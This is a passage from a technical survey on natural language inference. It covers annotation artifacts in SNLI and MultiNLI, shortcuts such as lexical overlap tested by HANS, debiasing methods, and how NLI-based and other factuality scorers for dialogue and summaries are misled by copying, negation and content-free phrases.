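If human conversations averaged 0.700, simulated ones averaging 0.728 and 0.672 would both score 0.96. The score therefore measures how closely simulated conversations resemble human ones, not how good they are. A simulator gains nothing by making every turn follow neatly from the last, and it can lose points for contradicting itself less than people do. Ten sets of simulated conversations scored between 0.874 and 0.962. $F$ also compares turns by different speakers, so it can count a difference between two people as a contradiction.

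A conversation may also have a low contradiction rate only because it was easy. *PICon* (2026) points out that most tests of persona consistency use casual chat or unrelated questions, which seldom expose contradictions. It also notes that NLI classifiers and language-model judges look for contradictions within a conversation. Neither shows whether a persona's claims agree with facts about the world or whether the persona gives the same answer when asked the same question again.

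### Replies based on a document

When a chatbot is supposed to pass on information from a document, entailment becomes relevant again, but the neutral label covers several very different kinds of reply. Dziri, Rashkin and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Groundedness in Dialogue Systems*, split it into three for their benchmark, BEGIN. They fine-tuned GPT-2 and T5 on Wizard of Wikipedia, a collection of conversations in which one person draws on passages from Wikipedia. Annotators then judged 8,113 of the models' replies against the passages. The shares below are for the development set:

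| Label | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Entailment | 33.6% | Gives the dates of Elvis Presley's birth and death as in the passage |
| Hallucination | 32.2% | Calls Tucson one of the most visited US cities, when the passage is about its television market |
| Generic | 27.5% | "It seems you might like skiing in the winter" |
| Off-topic | 6.1% | Mentions the invention of rayon in a conversation about Toyota |
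| Contradiction | 0.6% | Says most law schools offer a ten-year program, when the passage says three |

A detector that looks only for contradictions would miss almost every unsupported reply here, while a scorer that accepts only entailment would catch the hallucinations but also reject harmless generic replies. The generic and off-topic labels take precedence over the others, so a reply labeled generic can also contain hallucinated information. By the annotators' ratings, 78% of the generic replies may do so. Individual annotators agreed with the majority about 90% of the time with three labels and 75% with five.

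A reply can also be unsuitable even when the document supports it. In one example, someone says they love eating at Starbucks and asks whether the chatbot has been there. The chatbot replies with the company's original location and the year 1971, which are both in the document, but ignores the question. Annotators therefore rated whether a reply was cooperative separately from whether the document supported it.

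Detecting support is also a different skill from detecting contradictions between personal facts. With the labels reduced to the usual three, a T5 model classified 68.5% of the BEGIN test set correctly when trained on MultiNLI, but only 51.9% when trained on Dialogue NLI.

Personal remarks are the hardest to classify. An NLI model is correct to label "I love to take walks in the park" neutral towards a Wikipedia passage. The error comes from the scoring rule, which counts every neutral sentence, even small talk, as a failed attempt to report what the document says.

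Datasets treat such remarks differently. BEGIN counts them as hallucinations, on the grounds that a system meant to convey information from a document shouldn't invent experiences, while the annotators of the pancake example disregarded them. *DialFact* (2021), a benchmark for checking claims in conversations against Wikipedia, has the labels "supported", "refuted" and "not enough information". According to figures from Park and Zubiaga, all 1,389 personal claims in its test set are labelled "not enough information" and make up 35% of the claims with that label. The rest are factual claims that the evidence doesn't settle. A scorer that outputs only these three labels therefore can't distinguish a harmless remark from an unsupported factual claim.

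Steen and colleagues dealt with this by training the NLI model to ignore small talk. Another remedy is to check only the facts in a reply. *Q²* (2021) generates questions from the reply, answers them from the document, and uses NLI to compare the answers. For "I love Elvis! He was born in 1935", it might generate the question "When was Elvis born?" and find "January 8, 1935" in the document. That date entails "1935", so the fact passes. The remark about loving Elvis doesn't lower the score as long as the system doesn't generate a question about it.

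## What NLI models pick up from their annotators

The DECODE detector learned to recognise how workers write contradictions. The same problem affects SNLI and MultiNLI, the datasets most NLI scorers are trained on. Workers wrote the hypotheses to fit a given label, and their writing habits often reveal it.

### How the writing task leaves clues

Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) trace these clues to the instructions in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*. Workers can write a sentence that is definitely true by making the premise more general, one that might be true by adding a purpose or a detail, and a false one by negating something. All three habits appear in the hypotheses for one SNLI premise, "A woman selling bamboo sticks talking to two men on a loading dock". The last column shows a telltale pair of words for each label and how often hypotheses containing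 that pair have the label in SNLI's training data. These figures come from Román Jaimes (2025), *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling*.

| Label requested | Hypothesis | Telltale words |
|---|---|---|
| Entailment | "There are at least three people on a loading dock" | "a human", 93% |
| Neutral | "A woman is selling bamboo sticks to help provide for her family" | "tall human", 100% |
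| Contradiction | "A woman is not taking money for any of her sticks" | "nobody is", 100% |

To find such words, Gururangan and colleagues computed the pointwise mutual information between each word $w$ and label $l$:

$$\text{PMI}(w,l) = \log\frac{p(w,l)}{p(w)\,p(l)}$$

This is zero if the word is equally common with every label, and log 3 if it occurs with only one of three equally common labels. They added 100 to every count to keep rare words from topping the list.

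Some of the results reflect SNLI's photographs. "Sleeping" signals contradiction because it conflicts with almost any activity, and "cat" does so probably because many of the photographs show dogs. The instructions may also have influenced the workers. The example entailment, "There are animals outdoors", contains two of the most typical entailment words, and the example neutral sentence adds a purpose, "to catch a stick".

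Many words in SNLI hypotheses hint at the label, but each covers only a small part of the dataset. Each of the five words most typical of contradiction occurs in at most 3.2% of contradictory hypotheses. Length is also a clue. The median neutral hypothesis has nine tokens, while 60% of entailed ones have seven or fewer.

### Guessing the label without the premise

A hypothesis-only baseline measures how well these clues together predict the label. Gururangan and colleagues trained a simple classifier on only the single words and two-word sequences in the hypotheses. It labeled 67.0% of SNLI correctly, compared with 34.3% for always choosing the most common label. On the two MultiNLI test sets, it scored 53.9% and 52.3%, compared with about 35% for the most common label.

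Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, ran a neural version on ten datasets. It beat the most common label on six of them, including the first five below:

| Dataset | Origin of the hypotheses | Hypothesis only | Most common label |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | Workers wrote them for a given label | 69.0% | 34.3% |
| MultiNLI | Workers wrote them for a given label | 55.5% | 35.5% |
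| SPR | Templates about the participants in an event | 86.6% | 65.4% |
| SciTail | Science questions and their answers | 66.6% | 60.0% |
| FN+ | A program replaced words in the premise | 61.1% | 57.5% |
| SICK | Rules altered existing sentences | 56.9% | 56.9% |

The model's relative advantage was largest where workers had written the hypotheses to fit a label. Compared with always guessing the most common label, it scored twice as high on SNLI and more than 50% higher on MultiNLI, but only about a third higher on SPR. The model can also succeed without the premise for reasons other than writing habits. In SPR, it could label "Experts were sentient" true and "The campaign was sentient" false from what the words mean. In FN+, the program's replacements often produced ungrammatical sentences, such as "That is the way the system creations", which were usually not entailed.

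Román Jaimes repeated the test on SNLI with ELECTRA-Small, a compact pretrained model, which reached 89.4% accuracy with the premise and 61.6% without it. Román Jaimes concludes that any accuracy up to 61.6% probably comes from spurious correlations. This goes too far, because a model given both sentences may reach the right answer by comparing them even when the hypothesis alone would have been enough.

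Gururangan and colleagues tested how much full models depend on the clues by splitting the test pairs into those their hypothesis-only classifier got right ("easy") and those it got wrong ("hard"). The best of three full models scored 93.4% on the easy part of SNLI and 72.7% on the hard part. On MultiNLI the figures were 87.6% and 64.1%. These gaps suggest that full models rely heavily on the clues, but hard pairs may also be more difficult for other reasons.

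*Don't Learn, Ground* (2025) uses a more direct test, replacing the premises with uninformative ones so that models can use only the hypothesis. RoBERTa was 23.3 points more accurate on easy hypotheses than on hard ones, where it did worse than random guessing. Two methods that compare the hypothesis with a generated image stayed close to chance on the hard hypotheses.

Clues that help a model predict labels in one dataset can be useful, useless or misleading in another. In *Mitigating Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Datasets*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2019) tested hypothesis-only models on several datasets. Models trained on SNLI had a ROC AUC, averaged over the three labels, of 0.85 on SNLI itself, about 0.63 on MultiNLI and SICK, and 0.51 on JOCI, whose hypotheses were generated by a program. A model trained on MultiNLI scored 0.46 on JOCI, slightly worse than the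 0.5 expected from guessing.

### The overlap heuristic

Other shortcuts depend on both the premise and the hypothesis. Workers often wrote an entailed hypothesis by deleting words from the premise. In SNLI, 8.8% of entailed hypotheses contain only words from their premise, compared with 0.2% of the others. A model can therefore learn to predict entailment whenever the two sentences share most of their words.

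*Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) introduced HANS, a test set built to detect three versions of this shortcut. The last two columns show how many MultiNLI training pairs each version gets right and wrong. Each row includes the cases in the rows below it.

| Heuristic | The model assumes that a premise entails | Example of the error | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
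| Lexical overlap | Any sentence made from its words | "The doctor was paid by the actor", so "The doctor paid the actor" | 2,158 | 261 |
| Subsequence | Any run of consecutive words in it | "The doctor near the actor danced", so "The actor danced" | 1,274 | 72 |
| Constituent | Any complete grammatical unit in it | "If the artist slept, the actor ran", so "The artist slept" | 1,004 | 58 |

Even the 261 pairs that break the overlap heuristic may not teach a model to stop using it. In 133 of them, the premise contains a negation that the hypothesis lacks, as in "I don't care" and "I care". A model could handle those pairs by learning a second shortcut about negation.

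HANS has 30,000 pairs generated from templates, half of them entailments. The vocabulary makes every hypothesis plausible, so a model can't reject one for being implausible. McCoy and colleagues tested four models trained on MultiNLI, including BERT. All of them were almost always right when the answer was entailment. When it wasn't, their accuracy was mostly below 10%, although guessing would give 50%. BERT predicted entailment for every pair in which the subject and object had changed places, such as "The judge called the lawyer" and "The lawyer called the judge".

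People also find HANS harder than MultiNLI, but they don't make the same errors as the models. Crowdworkers were right on 75% of the entailments and 77% of the other pairs, and three linguists averaged 97%. McCoy and colleagues attribute BERT's failure mainly to its training data, because the same pretrained model does well on grammar tests that require identifying a sentence's subject.

*UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026), a recent replication, found the same problem after training BERT-base on MultiNLI three times with different random seeds. Average accuracy was 84.6% on MultiNLI but 9.5% on the HANS pairs where high overlap does not mean entailment. The standard deviation across the three runs was 0.2 points on MultiNLI and 9.8 points on those HANS pairs. Two models with similar MultiNLI scores can therefore differ in how strongly they rely on overlap, which affects a scorer whenever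 a faulty output reuses the words of its source.

### Individual styles, stereotypes and disagreement

A model can also learn the style of particular workers. Geva, Goldberg and Berant (2019) studied this in *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?* using MultiNLI, for which 380 people wrote about 400,000 examples and one of them wrote 9.6% of the total. Including each writer's identity in BERT's input raised its accuracy from 82.9% to 84.5%, so a worker's identity gives some information about the label. But BERT could not reliably identify even the five most productive workers from their sentences alone.

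Geva and colleagues then tested BERT on workers whose examples it had not seen in training. On MultiNLI, accuracy was up to five points lower than on a random split for some groups of workers, but higher for others. Adding some of a worker's examples to the training data made little difference, so the drops probably came from harder examples. The effect was much clearer in two smaller question-answering datasets. In one, OpenBookQA, accuracy fell by as much as 23 points. Individual style is therefore a minor problem in MultiNLI, but it could matter for a developer who trains a scorer on a few thousand pairs from a handful of people.

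The hypotheses can also reflect workers' assumptions about the people they describe. Gururangan and colleagues report that Rudinger, May and Van Durme (2017) found evidence of gender, racial, religious and age stereotypes in SNLI. The task makes this likely, because workers who have to add a plausible detail about a stranger in a photograph must rely mostly on assumptions. If many workers made the same assumption about women, for instance, a model could learn to associate it with a label. Removing negations and evening out sentence lengths would not prevent this.

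An artifact can arise even when every label is correct. Everyone may agree that "Nobody is outside" contradicts a premise about a crowded beach, and the problem arises only because "nobody" rarely occurs with the other labels. Disagreement about the label is a separate problem, in which people read the same pair and reach different answers, often for good reasons. McCoy and colleagues give the premise "The actor was helped by the judge" and the hypothesis "The actor helped the judge". Strictly this is neutral, since the two may have helped each other, but the premise also suggests that the help went one way, which would make it a contradiction. They combined neutral and contradiction into one label in HANS to avoid having to decide.

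Annotators also disagree because their background knowledge differs. In one example from *SEA-NLI* (Chomphooyod, Ngui and colleagues, 2026), the premise is that Dan bought a Golden Pillow from a Thai fruit stall, and the hypothesis is that he bought a bedding item. People who know that Golden Pillow is a variety of durian will call this a contradiction, while others may well choose entailment.

Balancing words across labels can remove an artifact, but researchers need several labels per pair to account for disagreement among annotators. On ChaosNLI, a set of contentious pairs with 100 labels each, Ravuru and Srivastava found that the language model Qwen3-32B agreed with the majority label 80.3% of the time. Annotators split almost evenly on some pairs, so even a careful reader would often disagree with the majority.

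### Changing the training data

Deleting the easy examples is not enough to remove annotators' habits from a dataset. Gururangan and colleagues point out that deleting every contradiction that contains "no" would make the word a sign of the other two labels. Models also learn useful facts from the easy examples, such as that dogs are animals.

Annotators for Adversarial NLI had to write examples that fooled a then-current model, so the dataset favours pairs that existing shortcuts get wrong. But collecting data this way is expensive, and new datasets can contain new artifacts. Selecting for a model's mistakes also favours pairs that are hard for other reasons, such as requiring unusual knowledge or having the wrong label.

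Another remedy is to add examples on which the shortcut fails. McCoy and colleagues enlarged MultiNLI by about 8% with 30,000 pairs built like those in HANS. After training on the enlarged set, BERT did very well on HANS, and its MultiNLI accuracy rose from 84.1% to 84.4%. To check whether BERT had memorised the templates, they repeated the training without some of the templates. BERT handled some of the missing types well, but was wrong on every pair in which a passive premise entailed the hypothesis. The training data still included many passive premises in pairs without entailment, so BERT may have learned a new shortcut, that a passive premise never entails the hypothesis.

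Román Jaimes used a language model to write contrastive pairs. Jaimes took SNLI pairs with telltale words, kept the hypothesis, and had the model change as little of the premise as possible to give the pair a different label. For the hypothesis "A tall human standing", for example, GPT-5 mini made the man in the premise tall, which changed the label from neutral to entailment. Each hypothesis now appears with two different labels, so its wording no longer predicts the answer. Two language models checked each new pair, and Jaimes discarded any pair that either one rejected.

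The main measure was consistency, the share of cases where a model labels both the original and the altered pair correctly. A hypothesis-only model always scores zero, because it gives both pairs the same label.

| Training of ELECTRA-Small | SNLI accuracy | Consistency |
|---|---|---|
| SNLI only | 89.4% | 63.5% |
| Then original and altered pairs | 84.1% | 81.0% |
| Then the same pairs mixed with random SNLI examples | 88.4% | 81.0% |

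Mixing in ordinary examples recovered most of the lost accuracy without reducing consistency. But the same procedure produced the altered pairs for both training and testing, so part of the gain may come from learning how GPT-5 mini edits a premise. The checkers also had to assume that anything a premise doesn't mention is absent from the scene. This fits how SNLI's workers labelled captions, but summary content that the source doesn't mention should be labelled neutral.

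### Reducing the weight of what a biased model can guess

Some remedies keep the data and change how much each example counts. Zhang and colleagues first estimated the probability $P(y\mid h)$ of each correct label $y$ from the hypothesis $h$ alone. They then gave the example the weight

$$w = \frac{1}{(1-\epsilon)\,P(y\mid h)+\epsilon}$$

With $\epsilon$ = 0, a contradiction whose label has an estimated probability of 0.95 given the hypothesis alone gets a weight of about 1.05, while an entailment whose label has a probability of 0.05 gets a weight of 20. If the estimates are accurate, this balances the clues in the hypotheses across labels. But a small error in a low probability changes the weight greatly, so a positive $\epsilon$ is used to limit the largest weights. With $\epsilon$ = 0.1, the weight of 20 falls to 6.9.

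The table gives accuracy in per cent for models trained on SNLI or MultiNLI. "Strong" means $\epsilon$ = 0.01 for SNLI and 0.02 for MultiNLI, and "mild" means 0.1.

| Training data | Weighting | Same dataset, all | Same dataset, hard part | SICK | JOCI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | None | 87.0 | 73.8 | 52.1 | 45.6 |
| SNLI | Mild | 83.6 | 76.0 | 53.5 | 47.8 |
| SNLI | Strong | 78.9 | 75.4 | 52.7 | 46.2 |
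| MultiNLI | None | 76.2 | 66.2 | 56.7 | 41.2 |
| MultiNLI | Mild | 71.5 | 66.1 | 58.4 | 48.8 |
| MultiNLI | Strong | 66.7 | 62.2 | 57.2 | 48.6 |

Mild weighting is better than strong weighting in every column. It lowers scores by three to five points on the original dataset and raises them by one to eight on the other two. On SICK, though, always choosing the most common label would get about 57%, so the improved models are still not good.

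In *Don't Take the Premise for Granted*, Belinkov, Poliak and colleagues (2019) train the model alongside a classifier that tries to predict the label from the model's representation of the hypothesis alone. The model learns to make this harder while still predicting the label from both sentences. Trained on SNLI, this method improved accuracy on nine of 12 other test sets, by 0.2 to 6.5 points, and lowered it on SNLI by up to 2.3 points. It also did 1.8 points worse on the hard part of SNLI, where it might have been expected to help.

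Belinkov and colleagues' second method, which pairs hypotheses with random premises during training, produced larger gains, including 31 points on SICK and 13 on SPR. But these gains only raised accuracy to 56.8% and 65.4%, almost exactly the same as always choosing the most common label. The model may therefore have learned to favour one label instead of making better use of the premise. The researchers also chose separate settings for each test set using labelled examples from it, which a developer may not have.

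A third approach, called product of experts, trains the main model alongside a simple one that receives only the suspected clues. Multiplying the two models' probabilities during training leaves the main model little to gain from learning what the simple one already predicts. In *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026), this reduced agreement with a hypothesis-only model from 49.85% to 45.00%, while SNLI accuracy changed by only 0.2 points. Some agreement should remain, because the hypothesis-only model is often correct.

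Ravuru and Srivastava tested the same approach on HANS. The first three columns of figures give accuracy on non-entailment pairs, and the last gives accuracy on all of HANS.

| Model | Lexical overlap | Subsequence | Constituent | All of HANS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 9.5% | 1.4% | 5.3% | 52.4% |
| BERT-base, product of experts | 54.3% | 15.3% | 29.0% | 63.8% |
| RoBERTa-base | 80.5% | 30.2% | 40.7% | 74.5% |
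| RoBERTa-base, product of experts | 88.4% | 36.4% | 52.0% | 78.0% |

The adjustment lowered BERT's score on MultiNLI by less than one point. Its improvement on lexical overlap is unreliable, since the three training runs reached 37%, 51% and 75%. On Adversarial NLI, the adjusted BERT was right 23% to 30% of the time, below the 33% expected from guessing.

### Newer and larger models

Changing the pretrained model helped more than adjusting the training. RoBERTa-base with ordinary training did better on all parts of HANS than BERT-base trained with product of experts. RoBERTa has a similar design to BERT but learned from far more text. RoBERTa-base still misclassified most subsequence and constituent pairs without entailment.

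Ravuru and Srivastava also tested which surface patterns each model relies on. They had GPT-4o propose patterns in MultiNLI, then used statistical tests to select ten associated with particular labels. GPT-4o then rewrote examples to remove a pattern without changing the correct label. If the tested model's probability for the associated label fell, the model had been relying on that pattern. BERT relied on nine of the ten patterns and RoBERTa on six, including word overlap, negation in the hypothesis, and a hypothesis much longer than the premise. Because the edits often removed several patterns at once, the test can overstate the effect of each one.

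A strong correlation in the data did not always affect the models. The pattern most closely tied to its label was a premise containing a word like "always" and a hypothesis containing a word like "never", which signals contradiction. Neither model measurably relied on this pattern, but the test had only 27 examples, so it could have missed a moderate effect.

All these experiments used fairly small classifiers, as most NLI scorers do, so they are weak evidence of how far the largest language models use such clues when judging a pair. There is better evidence that large models produce artifacts when they write the data. Chomphooyod and colleagues had GPT-5.2 write hypotheses about Southeast Asian culture. They told it not to create contradictions by adding "not", to leave words such as "possibly" out of neutral hypotheses, and to keep the hypotheses for each premise within four words of one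 another in length. A pilot had shown that certain frequent words went with particular labels, so they banned those words too.

They expected some artifacts to survive these rules, so they kept only pairs that both a word-counting classifier and DeBERTa, a pretrained NLI model, got wrong. Just 492 of 23,712 pairs passed in the first round. DeBERTa may have classified many of the other 98% correctly by understanding them rather than by relying on artifacts. Native speakers then reviewed the final dataset and changed 8.9% of the labels.

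## How annotators' habits and shortcuts reach the scores

A shortcut in an NLI dataset affects an evaluation only if it changes the scores that generated texts receive. The argument that this happens has four steps:

1. The training data contain a shortcut. The evidence is direct, since researchers have counted how often certain words, or heavy overlap, go with each label.
2. The model uses the shortcut. The evidence is again direct, but it comes from test pairs such as those in HANS, not from generated text.
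3. Generated text triggers the shortcut. Researchers can measure this for overlap. Chen, Liu and Qiu (2021), in *Are Factuality Checkers Reliable?*, report figures by which one system's summaries of CNN and Daily Mail articles took 71% of their three-word runs from the article. For negation and stereotypes, this step is an inference from the fact that summaries contain negations and describe people.
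4. The score moves for the wrong reason. Correlations between scores and copying only suggest this. Experiments that edit the text can show it directly.

None of the experiments below traces a shortcut all the way from an annotator's habit to a summary's score. Some of the best evidence concerns FactCC, which was trained on program-generated errors rather than crowdworkers' hypotheses. Its scores still favour copying, so annotators are only one source of the problem.

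### What each shortcut predicts

These invented examples show how three shortcuts would mislead a scorer:

| Shortcut | Source | Output | Correct label | Label the shortcut favours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap | "The mayor's lawyer accused the reporter of theft" | "The reporter accused the mayor's lawyer of theft" | Neutral | Entailment |
| Hypothesis-only cue | "The clinic stayed open during the strike" | "The clinic did not close during the strike" | Entailment | Contradiction |
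| Stereotype | "The nurse checked the chart" | "The woman checked the chart" | Neutral | Entailment |

Overlap should let through false sentences built from the source's own words, like the one about the home "built for inspection", and give faithful copies higher scores than faithful rewordings.

A negation in the output is likely to lower its score regardless of the source. Added detail is likely to do the same, because neutral hypotheses in SNLI tend to be longer and often give a purpose. For example, "The clinic stayed open during the strike to treat emergencies" could lose points even if that reason is in the source.

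The evidence on stereotypes comes from NLI pairs. *On Measuring and Mitigating Biased Inferences of Word Embeddings* (2019) built over two million pairs such as "The accountant ate a bagel" and "The man ate a bagel", all of which should be neutral. *Evaluating Gender Bias in Natural Language Inference* (2021) found that NLI models built on BERT, RoBERTa and BART all linked occupations to a gender, in line with employment statistics. Models trained on SNLI were more biased than those trained on MultiNLI. *Evaluating Gender Bias of Pre-trained Language Models in Natural Language Inference* (2023) points out that a model that stereotypes nurses as women would predict that "nurse" entails "woman". A scorer built on such a model would accept an invented "she" in a summary about a nurse.

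That last step remains an inference, because none of the three studies scored summaries. *BERTScore is Unfair* (2022) comes closer by comparing pairs of candidate texts with a reference free of stereotypes. In a gender example, every metric built on a pretrained language model gave the stereotyped candidate the higher score. The metrics it describes measure similarity, so the study shows that social bias can affect a score, but not that it affects NLI scores.

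### Scores that follow copying

Durmus, Ladhak and Hashimoto (2022), in *Spurious Correlations in Reference-Free Evaluation of Text Generation*, asked whether faithfulness scorers do better than density, a simple measure of copying. Density is the average length of the passages that a summary takes from its article, so it can't separate a faithful summary from an unfaithful one that copies just as much.

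They tested FactCC and DAE, Goyal and Durrett's checker of grammatical relations, on summaries of CNN and Daily Mail articles by 16 systems. For individual summaries, FactCC had a Spearman correlation of 0.36 with human ratings but 0.59 with density. DAE's correlations were 0.38 and 0.76. Density correlated with human ratings about as well as DAE did, and significantly better than FactCC.

These correlations don't prove that the scorers rely on copying. Faithfulness tends to rise with copying, so even an accurate scorer would correlate with density. Noise in the human ratings also lowers their correlation with any other measure. Still, DAE's correlation with density is about twice that of the human ratings, a large gap to attribute to noise.

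Rankings of whole systems give stronger evidence. Durmus and colleagues picked out the systems that people had rated above 4.5 out of 5 for faithfulness and whose density was below 30. These systems all copy fairly little, so density can't help to rank them. The table shows how often each measure put two systems in the same order as people did:

| Measure | All pairs of systems | Pairs of faithful systems that copy little |
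|---|---|---|
| Density | 81.0% | 40.5% |
| FactCC | 78.9% | 38.3% |
| DAE | 80.4% | 37.9% |
| FactCC's data, ELECTRA model | 77.9% | 27.7% |
| The same, trained to ignore density | 85.3% | 59.2% |

Among the faithful systems, both scorers did worse than chance. The exact figures are uncertain because there are few such systems and their human ratings are close together, but these are the systems developers most need to compare.

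The last two rows come closest to a causal test. Durmus and colleagues trained ELECTRA on FactCC's data, then trained it again alongside a second predictor that tried to recover a summary's density from the model's internal representation. The model learned a representation that made density hard to recover, much as Belinkov and colleagues' model learned one that made the label hard for a hypothesis-only classifier to recover. The model's correlation with density fell to 0.28, and its accuracy on the difficult pairs rose by more than 30 points. Such a large gain suggests that relying on copying had been causing errors.

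Dialogue scores also correlate with simple properties of the text. Durmus and colleagues compared three metrics of response quality, none of them NLI scorers, with the reply's length and its perplexity, which measures how improbable the text is under a language model. On Persona-Chat, the best of the three metrics, USL-H, had a correlation of 0.50 with human ratings and 0.51 with length. On Topical-Chat, another collection of conversations, length and perplexity together agreed with human ratings better than any of the three metrics did.

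They also tested a scorer that Dziri and colleagues had trained on MultiNLI and on altered evidence to judge whether a document supports a reply. Its scores correlated at 0.37 with human labels and 0.51 with density, and density alone correlated significantly better with the human labels. This scorer did learn partly from crowdworkers' hypotheses, but the evidence is again only correlational.

### False copies that pass

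Chen and colleagues took sentences from news articles, which are faithful by definition, and used rules to replace a word with its antonym, edit a number or swap a name. In one altered sentence, children decorated eggs on the lawn of the "black house". They ran six checkers on the altered sentences, three of them trained on MultiNLI without its neutral pairs. FEQA, the only one not based on entailment, generates questions and compares answers.

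The table shows the share of sentences each checker accepted as faithful, calculated from the reported accuracies. Chen and colleagues treat the reference summaries, which were published with the articles, as faithful.

| Checker | Exact copies | Copies with an antonym | Reference summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, MultiNLI | 76.5% | 71.5% | 77.1% |
| RoBERTa, MultiNLI | 92.9% | 87.6% | 52.1% |
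| ELECTRA, MultiNLI | 79.7% | 73.8% | 74.2% |
| DAE | 67.0% | 65.2% | 77.7% |
| FactCC | 72.5% | 65.1% | 40.6% |
| FEQA | 81.0% | 72.2% | 36.9% |

Reversing a word's meaning lowered acceptance by only two to nine points. In a hand check of 50 antonym sentences, 90% had the right label, so mislabeled test items explain little of why the drop was so small. RoBERTa, FactCC and FEQA were much more likely to accept a false near-copy than a reference summary, as expected if they rely on the overlap shortcut. Acceptance by BERT and DAE also fell little when a word's meaning was reversed, but they did not favor copied text over reference summaries, which they accepted at least as often as exact copies.

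The MultiNLI models were again at a disadvantage because each premise was a whole article, with an average length of 779 tokens. A model that can't find the relevant sentence may rely on overall similarity instead. The results therefore don't show how well a scorer that compares single sentences would do.

Annotators' habit of leaving out details seems to have helped the models trained on MultiNLI. FactCC often rejected faithful sentences that only left out a detail, which accounted for 31% of the 140 mistakes that Chen and colleagues examined. The MultiNLI models did not have this problem when the researchers deleted clauses and phrases from copied sentences. Chen and colleagues suggest that the models had already learned this pattern from MultiNLI.

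Overlap also misleads scorers that don't use NLI. One summary in SummEval mixed names from an article about Liverpool football club with garbled claims about a player. Experts rated its consistency 2 out of 5. Adeola reports that an embedding model trained to be sensitive to facts gave it a similarity of 0.89, compared with 0.41 from the original model. The trained model evidently gave more weight to the matching names than to the errors in how they were related.

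### Harmless edits and empty phrases

Ramprasad and Wallace (2024), in *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?*, tested newer scorers, including SummaC-Conv, AlignScore, MiniCheck and GPT-4o-mini as a language-model judge. They first trained a small classifier to predict human labels from surface features such as shared word pairs, shared names and relative length. They counted a summary as easy if the classifier was confident and correct, and as hard if it was confident and wrong.

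Every scorer did worse on the hard summaries, and SummaC-Conv's results fell sharply. This is weaker evidence than it may seem. The hard group consists of cases where surface features suggest the wrong label, so any scorer that uses those features, even reasonably, will do worse there. Summaries with wrong human labels are also likely to be in that group.

A second test used faulty summaries that people had corrected with minimal edits. A good scorer should give the corrected version a higher score, and its score should stay the same when a rewrite keeps the facts the same. SummaC-Conv's scores did not rise after the corrections. For most scorers, adding an irrelevant sentence from the source to the faulty summary raised the score about as much as correcting the error, or more.

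When Ramprasad and Wallace rewrote sentences to add negation without changing the meaning, MiniCheck and UniEval often gave lower scores, as expected from hypothesis-only cues. For instance, one rewrite changed "The author mistakenly believed their ACT test was on a certain day" to say that the author did not realise the test was not on that day. Negation also had the largest effect on both scorers in the long-document stress test by Mujahid and colleagues, though many of the rewrites there were probably false. Ramprasad and Wallace only spot-checked their rewrites, so some of the lower scores in their test may be deserved too.

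The most striking test added phrases with no factual content. Ramprasad and Wallace looked for word pairs typical of high-scoring summaries and found ones such as "the document" and "document discusses". They then added either the unfinished phrase "The document discusses" or a sentence asserting that the summary agrees with the document. On average this raised the scores of SummaC-Conv, AlignScore, UniEval and MiniCheck by 0.1 to 0.15. The table shows their hand-picked examples, with the mean of the first two scores added for comparison:

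| Scorer | Summary alone | Phrase alone | Summary with phrase | Mean of the first two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SummaC-Conv | 0.26 | 0.99 | 0.85 | 0.63 |
| AlignScore | 0.33 | 0.93 | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| UniEval | 0.48 | 0.99 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| MiniCheck | 0.005 | 0.98 | 0.49 | 0.49 |

Averaging over sentences would explain the whole increase for UniEval and MiniCheck, but the increase for SummaC-Conv and AlignScore is larger than averaging would produce. Averaging also can't explain why the phrase alone scores above 0.9. Even if "The document discusses" is trivially true of any document, a scorer that rewards it is measuring something other than whether the summary's claims have support.

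GPT-4o-mini's scores hardly changed when the phrases were added, and it was the most reliable at telling corrections from harmless edits. But it sometimes preferred a true summary to one that the article supported. Ramprasad and Wallace tested it on Wikipedia articles rewritten to state something false. A summary that repeats the false statement should then score higher, because the article supports it, but GPT-4o-mini gave the true, unsupported summary a higher score in 3.1% of cases. With unaltered articles, it preferred the unsupported summary only 0.2% of the time.

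ChatGPT, an earlier judge, was also vulnerable to overlap in wording between a summary and its source. In *ChatGPT as a Factual Inconsistency Evaluator for Text Summarization*, Luo, Xie and Ananiadou (2023) describe an article reporting that people on welfare payments made up half of a rental company's income. The summary dropped "half of", and ChatGPT called it consistent. When the researchers also showed it the correct version, it chose that one and explained the difference.

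### When one system copies more than another

A bias towards copying does little harm when all the systems under comparison copy equally. When they don't, it can reverse the ranking. Suppose a scorer gives these average scores:

| | Faithful | Unfaithful |
|---|---|---|
| Copied summaries | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| Reworded summaries | 0.70 | 0.20 |

The scorer separates faithful from unfaithful summaries well within each row. Now suppose that system A copies 90% of its summaries and system B only 30%. Of A's summaries, 80% are faithful in each row, while all of B's are faithful. Their average scores are:

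| | Copied summaries | Reworded summaries | All summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| System A, 80% faithful | 0.84 | 0.60 | 0.82 |
| System B, 100% faithful | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.76 |

B scores higher on both kinds of summary but lower overall, because most of its summaries are of the lower-scoring kind. Scoring more summaries would not fix this, since the error comes from the mix of summaries and not from chance.

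Ladhak, Durmus and colleagues (2021), in *Faithful or Extractive?*, show why the comparison is difficult even with human judges. They sorted training examples into four groups by coverage, the share of a summary's words that occur in the article, and trained a BART model on each group. On a headline-writing task, people judged 71.8% of outputs faithful for the model that copied least (50% coverage) and 89.2% for the model that copied most (87% coverage). Scores from three automatic metrics, an entailment model, FactCC and DAE, also rose with coverage.

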